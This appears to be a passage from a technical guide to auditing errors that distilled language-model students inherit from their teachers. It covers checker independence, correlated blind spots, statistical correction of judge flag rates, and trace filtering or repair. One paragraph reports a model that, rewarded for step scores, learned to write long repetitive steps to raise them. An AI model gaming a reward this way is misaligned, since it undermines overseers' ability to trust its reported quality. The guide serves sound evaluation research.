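Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, using models with up to 72 billion parameters on tasks that included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked those of another model in its family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that solved problems more accurately also tended to accept more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

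Self-checking produced only a small gain partly because the models had already checked much of their work while solving the problems. Qwen3 models questioned their own work in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, judging by phrases such as "let me check". A second check therefore had fewer obvious mistakes left to find, and the errors that remained were ones the model had already missed once.

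The step-level results from Hard2Verify are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of wrong steps in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be hard for any model to find, not just Gemini. The medical study separated these two explanations, but Pandit and colleagues did not. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance of correct steps varied least with which model wrote them, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all steps from every model. This comparison of three models shows that self-checking ability varies, but not how much of the difference comes from authorship.

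### Preference for a relative's student

All the measurements above test whether a judge accepts or rejects a wrong answer or step. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a judge favors a student that learned either from the judge itself or from a related model. An auditor has to worry about this relationship between judge and student, although the paper measures preference rather than error detection.

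They trained one student on text written by GPT-4o and another on text by Gemini 1.5, then had judges choose between the two students' replies to open-ended questions. If w(A, B) is the win rate that judge B gives to teacher A's student, the excess for student A is

[w(A, A) − m] / m, where m is the average of w(A, A) and w(A, B).

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If a student's win rate averages 50% across the two judges, a score of 23.6% corresponds to about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other judge.

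| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge is effectively the teacher's teacher, and its preference is nearly as strong as for its own student. Being from the same company matters much less than having trained on the judge's text. The pattern does not hold for every pair of models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers and judges, the average score for a Mistral student was about zero.

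A judge that prefers its student's replies may still catch their false steps. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, and much of it came from presentation. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it recognises the writer doesn't guard against leakage.

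One follow-up test came closer to measuring errors by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 wrongly preferred replies from models trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly preferred the other reply, by 17.8 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but telling the judge about the bias did not help. The test still covered only whole replies, not individual steps.

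### The case for using the teacher anyway

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* provides the best evidence in the teacher's favour. It includes the experiment in which a teacher continued 85 wrong solutions by a small Qwen3 student and often reached the same wrong answer. The teacher's success rate fell from 82% when it was given only the problem to 29% when it was also given most of the student's solution.

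The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same partial solutions without showing it the right answer. A separate judge that had the answer found that between 73% and 81% of the flagged errors were real. This share hardly depended on how often the teacher recovered from the student's mistakes when continuing a solution. It was 73% where the teacher rarely recovered and 74% where it nearly always did. A teacher can therefore follow an error when it continues a solution but still point it out when asked.

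These percentages are precision, the share of flags that are correct, and do not measure how many errors the teacher missed. If a solution has 12 wrong steps and the teacher flags four steps, three of them correctly, its precision is 75% but its recall is 25%. High precision is also easier to achieve once a solution has gone wrong, because the researchers counted a flag as correct if the flagged step repeated or built on the first mistake. The judge was another Qwen3 model, so it might have marked some of the teacher's false flags as correct.

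The experiment also leaves out inherited errors, which matter most here. All 85 solutions were to problems that the teacher usually solved by itself, so the mistakes were the student's own. A teacher may be a good checker for such mistakes, including the false statements a student makes when it copies an expert's style without having the knowledge. The result gives little evidence about whether a teacher would catch a wrong step or habit that the student learned from it.

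Software testing provides another counterexample. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them, then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught. The model's own tests caught 85.1%. A second copy of the model, which started in a fresh context and wrote some of its tests before seeing the code, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, following the same procedure as the second copy, caught 85.1%, so a checker from another company did no better than the model's own tests.

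Sion and April note that this comparison can't separate the effect of using a different provider from the effect of using a less capable tester. For an auditor, it matters more that all the programs Claude wrote were correct. Its tests missed faults because it overlooked certain interactions. A fresh context helps with such oversights, but it may not help with a false belief, which the second copy would share.

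*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four reasons a model might successfully check its own work. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up or recompute a fact, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. Comparing attempts, like majority voting, can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Looking things up and using a checklist are more promising for inherited errors, since both can bring in information the model didn't use when it wrote the solution.

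### Why more checkers of the same kind add little

Two checkers that each catch 80% of the errors will together catch 96% only if their misses are unrelated, so that the second catches 80% of what the first missed.

Suppose instead that all checkers in a family miss the same 15% of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first checker catches 80, which is 94% of the 85 that the family can detect. A second checker from the same family can catch at most the other five. If it also catches 94% of those, it finds 4.7 more, and the total is 84.7%.

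Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a general formula for the errors that remain. Rearranged to give recall, it is

recall = (1 − c) [1 − (1 − s)ᵐ],

where c is the share of errors that the family can't see, s is each checker's chance of catching any other error, and m is the number of checkers. The example has c = 0.15 and s = 0.80/0.85 = 0.94.

| Number of checkers | Recall if misses are unrelated | Recall with a 15% shared blind spot |
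|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | just under 85% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | never above 85% |

False alarms have no such limit. If the auditor acts whenever any checker flags an error, false alarms add up with each extra checker, just as they do with each extra step.

The formula treats all visible errors as equally easy to catch. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) instead gives each error its own probability α of passing a check. The chance that an error passes k checks is then the average of αᵏ. For k > 1, this is larger than (average α)ᵏ unless every error has the same α, because each check leaves a higher proportion of errors the checker tends to miss.

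Han works through a case in which half of the solutions are right. The checker accepts every right solution and catches 70% of the wrong ones, and any two of its verdicts on the same wrong solution have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% would be wrong.

The two papers agree on what to do but differ on whether there is always a limit to what more checking can achieve. According to Gutiérrez, no number of checkers from one family can reduce the remaining errors below the blind spot, and going further requires a new source of evidence, such as tools, human expertise or independently trained models. In Han's model, there is a limit only if some errors pass every check. Otherwise more checks keep helping, but ever more slowly. Han also shows that more checks can do harm when the checker rejects some right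 answers. In one example, the share of accepted solutions that are right peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty.

Neither paper measures a real blind spot. Han tests the theory on simulated data, and the 15% in the example above is an illustration. Hard2Verify reports one practical result that fits the theory. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over 4 to 16 quick step-by-step checks by a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and the vote was hardly better than a single check. Letting the model reason for longer in one check raised its score from 60 to 71, although longer reasoning may not correct a false belief either.

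### Ranking the options

The table orders the options roughly from least to most independent of the teacher.

| Checker | What it may share with the teacher | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher in a fresh context | All of its knowledge and habits | Only computing time, with no new model to set up |
| Another model from its family | Much of the training data and architecture | Similar, and less if the model is smaller |
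| A model from another family | Common sources and common misconceptions | Similar, plus access to a second provider |
| Tools or formal proof | Errors made in translating the step | Very low for each calculation, high for translating ordinary language |
| People with expertise | Mistakes that experts also make | Highest |

A checker that trained on the teacher's outputs belongs near the top of the table, whatever company made it. The preference leakage scores for inheritance suggest this, though they don't measure missed errors. Model names can be misleading. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's traces, so between them they are related to three model families. A process reward model also belongs near the top if the teacher or a related model labelled its training steps.

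Models from different families are not fully independent either. Kim and colleagues found that models with no known connection often chose the same wrong option. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An auditor who adds a third or fourth family should therefore expect less from each.

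An unrelated checker helps little if it is bad at catching errors. Claude Sonnet 4 was unrelated to GPT-5 and Gemini, but it accepted almost all of their wrong steps. Once the auditor has one good checker, however, a weaker unrelated one may be the best addition. If the first catches 80% of the errors, the second catches half of all errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 90%. In the example above, adding a second strong checker from the first one's family raises the total to only 84.7%.

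Running a calculation or verifying a formal proof by machine is the most independent check of the steps it can handle, because the result doesn't depend on what any model has learned. The weak point is translating the steps into code or formal statements, which should not be done by the teacher or a related model. A translator that has learned the false rule that digits cancel might write that rule down as a premise.

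People can judge steps that no program can run, but they are slow. Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps in Hard2Verify, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. Even experts disagree, as the two annotators in Uesato and colleagues' experiment often did. It makes sense to use people mainly to measure how well automated checkers work and to settle disputed steps.

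For most audits, the best main checker is therefore a strong model from another family with no known training on the teacher's text, supported by calculation wherever a step allows it. The teacher can serve as an extra checker because the errors it flags may well be real, but its approval is weak evidence of correctness.

### Testing the checker on the student's own errors

A checker's score on a public benchmark may be a poor guide to how well it catches inherited errors. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors in a benchmark where 5% of the errors are of kinds it can't detect. It therefore catches about 84% of the rest. If 40% of a particular student's errors are of kinds it can't detect, and it catches the rest at the same rate, it will catch only about 51% of that student's errors. Tests with planted errors have the same weakness.

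Han argues that when models check each other, the test set must consist of the generator's own mistakes, because another model's mistakes would test for a different blind spot. For a distilled student, experts should label a random sample of its steps without seeing the checker's flags. The sample must include unflagged steps, because flagged steps contain none of the errors that the checker missed. It also has to be fairly large. If a checker catches 80 of 100 wrong steps, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is still about 71% to 87%.

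The auditor can then divide the wrong steps into those the teacher also produces when given only the prompt and those it doesn't. Suppose a checker from the teacher's family catches 50% of the first group and 80% of the second. It may share the teacher's blind spot, or the teacher's errors may be hard for any checker to find. Running an unrelated checker on the same steps helps distinguish these explanations. If it catches 75% of the first group and 80% of the second, the teacher's errors are not especially difficult to find, and the first checker probably shares the blind spot. The medical study used the same logic when it had every model judge every other model's errors.

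Running one checker twice on the same wrong steps shows how much repetition can help. If m₁ is the share of wrong steps it accepts in a single run and m₂ is the share it accepts in both, Han's estimate of the correlation between verdicts is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)].

Suppose a checker accepts 30% of 200 wrong steps in each of two runs. If the verdicts in the two runs were unrelated, it would accept about 18 of the same wrong steps both times. If it accepts 31 both times, the correlation between the runs (ρ) is about 0.3, and further runs will help much less than they would if the verdicts were unrelated. A high ρ is a reason to use a different kind of checker instead of running the same one again.

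Two runs are enough to estimate this correlation, but they can't show whether a checker misses certain errors every time or only almost every time. In Han's simulations, a checker that always missed a tenth of the errors looked almost the same after five runs as one that caught those errors 3% of the time. The difference became clear only at 50 runs per error.

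## Running the combined audit and acting on it

Since the two checks catch different errors, an audit should use both. Suppose the auditor has problems the student did not train on, an answer key the teacher did not write, and a step-level checker from another model family. The audit then runs in this order:

1. Sample several solutions to each problem at temperature 1, because greedy decoding can hide an error the student makes only sometimes.
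2. Compare every final answer with the key, and count the solutions with wrong answers as faulty.
3. Run the step-level checker, above all on the solutions with right answers. On the others it can only help to locate the error.
4. Have people mark every step in a random subset of solutions, including solutions and steps that neither check flagged.
5. Use their marks to measure the checker's recall and false alarm rate, then estimate how often the student makes errors.

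Neither check shows whether an error is inherited. To find out, the auditor has to repeat the audit on the untrained student and, if there is one, on a control student.

An auditor who skips the human marking can't know what the checker missed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the check's model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass or fail verdict did not depend on its notes or scores. An auditor should therefore read some of a checker's written comments as well as its verdicts.

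The people who mark the steps should not see the checker's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, lists among its weaknesses that the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which pulls them towards agreeing with it.

### A case with 1,000 solutions

Suppose a student writes four solutions to each of 250 problems. Of the 1,000 solutions, 200 contain an inherited error. Sixty of these end in a wrong answer and 140 in a right one. The other 800 are sound and have right answers. The step-level checker flags 70% of the faulty solutions with wrong answers, 50% of the faulty solutions with right answers, and 10% of the sound ones.

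| Check | Faulty solutions found | Recall | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 60 | 30% | 0 |
| Steps | 42 + 70 = 112 | 56% | 80 |
| Both | 60 + 70 = 130 | 65% | 80 |
| Both, with a shared blind spot | 60 + 28 = 88 | 44% | 80 |

Adding the step-level check more than doubles the number of faulty solutions found. It flags 150 solutions with right answers, but only 70 of them are faulty, so a person should review those flags before anyone acts on them.

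In the last row, the checker shares a blind spot with the teacher, and its recall on right answers with faulty steps falls from 50% to 20%. The final-answer check still finds 60 faulty solutions because the answer key is independent. The checker adds only 28 more and still raises 80 false alarms.

### From the flag rate to the error rate

The step-level checker flags 192 of the 1,000 solutions, or 19.2%, which is close to the true error rate of 20%. The two rates are close only because the checker's 88 misses and 80 false alarms happen to nearly cancel out. If only 5% of the solutions were faulty, the same checker would flag 12.3%.

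An auditor who knows the checker's recall and false alarm rate can correct for this. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flags come from two sources:

flag rate = recall × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate).

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

In the example this is (0.192 − 0.10) / (0.56 − 0.10) = 0.20. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. It assumes that recall is higher than the false alarm rate, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the two were equal, the checker would flag sound and faulty solutions equally often, so the flag rate would be the same however many solutions were faulty.

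The 56% recall is an average that holds only for this mix of right and wrong answers, so correcting the flag rate separately for solutions with right answers is safer. The checker flags 150 of those 940 solutions, so an estimated (0.1596 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 14.9% of them, or 140, contain errors. Adding the 60 solutions with wrong answers gives a total of 200.

### Uncertain recall widens the estimate

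In practice, the auditor has to estimate recall from the solutions people have marked. Suppose people mark 200 solutions and find 40 faulty ones. Because 40 is a small sample, a measured recall of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 70%. The estimated error rate would be 30% if recall were 41% and 15% if it were 70%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes all the sources of uncertainty. Written for error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

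[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + e² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where p is the flag rate among n solutions, e the error rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. People have marked m₀ sound solutions and m₁ faulty ones. The last line of the table uses a method described below.

| How the auditor estimates the 20% error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction, with recall and false alarm rate known exactly | 15% to 25% |
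| Correction, with both estimated from 200 marked solutions | 8% to 32% |
| Share of faulty solutions among the 200, ignoring the checker | 14% to 26% |
| That share, adjusted with the checker's flags | 15% to 25% |

The correction gives a wider interval here than ignoring the checker. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a checker is worth using. At an error rate of 20%, the checker would need to catch about 89% of faulty solutions and pass about 89% of sound ones. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier test.

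A weaker checker can still improve the human estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, got the most dependable results from a method called PPI++, which computes

estimate = h + λ(p − pₕ).

Here h is the share of marked solutions that people found faulty, p is the flag rate on all solutions, and pₕ is the flag rate on the marked ones. Suppose people find 18% faulty, and the checker flags 17% of the marked solutions but 19.2% of all of them. The marked sample was probably a little cleaner than average, so the method raises the estimate to 19.0%, using the best weight λ for this checker, about 0.47. If the checker were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near the human result of 18%.

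These intervals treat the 1,000 solutions as independent, but the four solutions to each problem tend to share errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has several reviews of each scientific paper, so it redraws whole papers at random 10,000 times. Each time, it also redraws the judge's recall and false alarm rate within their uncertainty. An auditor can use the same method, redrawing whole problems instead of papers.

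The correction can fail completely when the false alarm rate is estimated from very few marks. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the equivalent figure for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Reporting a comparison with the untrained student

Interpreting a student's error rate after distillation requires knowing its rate before. Both versions of the student should solve the same problems, and the analysis should pair their results by problem. Suppose each version writes one solution to each of 1,000 problems, and the distilled student makes errors in 200 solutions and the undistilled one in 170. If the auditor treats these as separate samples, the difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of −0.4 to 6.4. If both versions make errors on 110 of the same problems, a paired analysis narrows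 the interval to 0.6 to 5.4, which excludes zero.

The auditor should measure the checker's recall and false alarms separately for each version of the student. Suppose both students make errors in 20% of their solutions, but the checker shares a blind spot with the teacher, so it misses more of the distilled student's errors. As in the last row of the first table, its recall on right answers with faulty steps drops to 20%, and its flag rate falls from 19.2% to 15%. If the auditor corrects the 15% flag rate using the checker's 56% recall on the untrained student, the distilled student's error rate appears to be 11%, when it is still 20% and distillation has only made the errors harder to detect.

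Fiedler found a real case of this problem using biology questions and Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Measuring its error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. When a judge is this weak, the auditor needs more human marks or a better judge.

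The judge should not know which student wrote a solution, so the auditor should repeat part of the comparison with the writing styles swapped, as in the medical audit. The judge should also work without the reference answer, since judges tend to follow it. Withholding the answer probably makes little difference to how well the judge finds wrong steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, four models looked for wrong steps in three groups of PRMBench problems, and showing them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

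The audit should also report results by type of step, such as planning, calculation and stating conditions, and give the number of human-marked errors behind each recall figure. The checker needs a category for each type of error. The coffee chatbot's judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it put 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation and cart contents under "brand voice".

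### Dropping faulty traces

If the audit finds inherited errors, the developer can clean the teacher's traces and train a new student. Suppose the 1,000 solutions in the example were training traces. Dropping those with wrong answers would leave 940, 14.9% of them faulty. Dropping everything that either check flagged would leave 790, 8.9% of them faulty. With the shared blind spot, 13.5% of the remaining traces would be faulty.

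Cleaner traces do not always produce a more accurate student. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) report in *Stepwise-Querying* that students trained on unfiltered traces beat students trained only on traces with right answers, though they give no scores for this comparison. In a related test on grade-school mathematics, adding wrong-answer traces with mostly valid steps raised the accuracy of four students by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while adding those with few valid steps lowered it for all four. This suggests that a filter on final answers discards useful reasoning.

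Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained students on mathematics traces by Qwen3-8B. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Training traces | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general reasoning | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Wrong answers only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
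| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 76.7 |

Compared with using both kinds of trace, filtering slightly improved results in mathematics but lowered them by more than 10 points in general reasoning. Tian and colleagues think that wrong-answer traces are more varied and so discourage the student from memorising a few solution patterns. Many of those traces may not have contained bad reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 3,660 of the wrong-answer mathematics traces by type of error, it put 71% under "Evaluation System", a name that suggests a problem with the answer check.

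Filtering helped in other experiments. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, kept only traces that had right answers and that a model judge considered logically valid. Without these two filters, average accuracy on three tests fell from 69.8% to 65.7% for a Mistral student and from 69.6% to 56.1% for a Gemma student. They removed both filters together, so the result doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

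Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, tested the filters separately on a Llama 3.1 8B student. Its average accuracy on seven text-based tests was 44.7% with the answer filter, 41.0% with a judge filter and 42.8% with no filter. The no-filter figure may be a mistake, since the scores behind it are identical to those of a student trained without reasoning traces. The paper also gives an average of 41.8% for training on the teacher's ordinary traces. Only the answer filter improved on either baseline.

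These comparisons all measure the students' accuracy, and none counts the wrong steps the students wrote after training. A student trained on unfiltered traces could be more accurate overall and still cancel digits more often.

### Combining step and outcome scores

Developers can also use step scores while training a student by reinforcement learning, in which the student writes solutions and learns from rewards for right answers. The simplest method adds the average step score to the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 47.3% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% for one rewarded for answers alone. The first model had learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average step score.

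The paper's own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. For each problem, the model writes more solutions than training will use. PROF ranks the ones with right answers by their average step score and keeps the highest. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either the lowest-scoring or a random selection. It balances the numbers of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. If five of eight solutions have right answers and PROF keeps four, it keeps the two best-scoring of those five and two with wrong answers.

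The Qwen model reached 51.7% with PROF, and still reached between 50.5% and 51.0% when PROF used a smaller, weaker PRM. On a small Llama model, PROF beat ordinary training (25.4% against 23.6%) only when it chose the wrong-answer solutions at random. Choosing them by step score gave 22.7%, perhaps because the PRM was less reliable on text from a different model family.

PROF was less effective at detecting errors. Before training, 26.3% of the Qwen model's right answers had flawed reasoning, as judged by a Claude model. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. These figures imply that 17.9% of the remaining solutions were still flawed and that PROF had discarded 44% of the sound ones. A developer with plenty of solutions can spare the sound ones it loses, but an auditor could not use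 PROF to decide which solutions are faulty.

After training with PROF, 6% of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after ordinary training. The model was trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, so the result doesn't show whether PROF removes inherited errors.

### Correcting the first wrong step

The developer can keep the part of a faulty solution that comes before the first error and train the student to continue correctly from there. If a student plans to simplify 12/24 and then wrongly cancels the digit 2 in both numbers, the plan can stay, and the student practises the next step. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) developed this method in *CausalOPD* for fault diagnosis in ventilation systems, diagnosis of respiratory disease, and legal judgments on insider trading.

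The student, Qwen3-8B, first trains on traces from its teacher, a much larger Qwen model. The teacher checks these traces against written rules for the subject and revises them until every step passes. The student then writes its own solutions, and the teacher labels each step as verified, violated or unresolved. If every step before the first violation is verified, the student trains on repaired continuations from that point, then writes its own, earning rewards for valid steps and correct conclusions. Training starts with errors in reading the evidence, moves on to errors about causes, and ends with errors in the conclusion. The student writes new solutions in each round, so the corrections address its current mistakes.

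The table shows averages over the three subjects.

| Training method | Right conclusions | Every step verified | Right conclusions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces | 68.2% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| Student's solutions, corrected by the teacher | 72.9% | 59.7% | 15.7% |
| Same rewards as CausalOPD, applied to whole solutions | 77.1% | 64.4% | 9.2% |
| CausalOPD | 88.6% | 83.2% | 4.4% |

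Starting training at the first wrong step accounts for much of the improvement, since training on whole solutions with the same rewards helped far less. The written rules were just as important. When the teacher relied on its own judgement instead, only 60.7% of solutions had every step verified, and 15.8% of solutions with a correct conclusion contained a wrong step. This fits the concern about shared blind spots.

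The evaluation is fairly strong. A separate scorer compared the students' steps with reference reasoning not used in training, and human raters who did not know which method had produced each solution agreed with the scorer on 91% to 92% of a sample. But Zhang and colleagues did not trace any errors to the teacher. The method also needs written rules that cover most steps, which few subjects already have, and a student that states its evidence, rule and conclusion in separate fields.

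### Testing a repair

Showing that a student has an error and showing that removing it improves accuracy require separate evidence. The CausalOPD experiments include a student that earned rewards only for correct conclusions. Compared with the student trained on the teacher's traces, it reached more correct conclusions in all three subjects (an average of 70.5% versus 68.2%), but fewer of its solutions had every step verified (an average of 48.1% versus 52.6%). A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in verified solutions.

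To test a repair, the developer can train three students from the same checkpoint: one on the original traces, one on the repaired or filtered traces, and one on the original traces with the same number dropped at random. The third student shows how much of any change comes from having less data. People should mark steps from all three, because a checker that guided the repair can't reveal the errors it missed. If the second student makes fewer inherited errors than the other two but its final answers are no more accurate, the repair has still worked for anyone who relies on the written reasoning.
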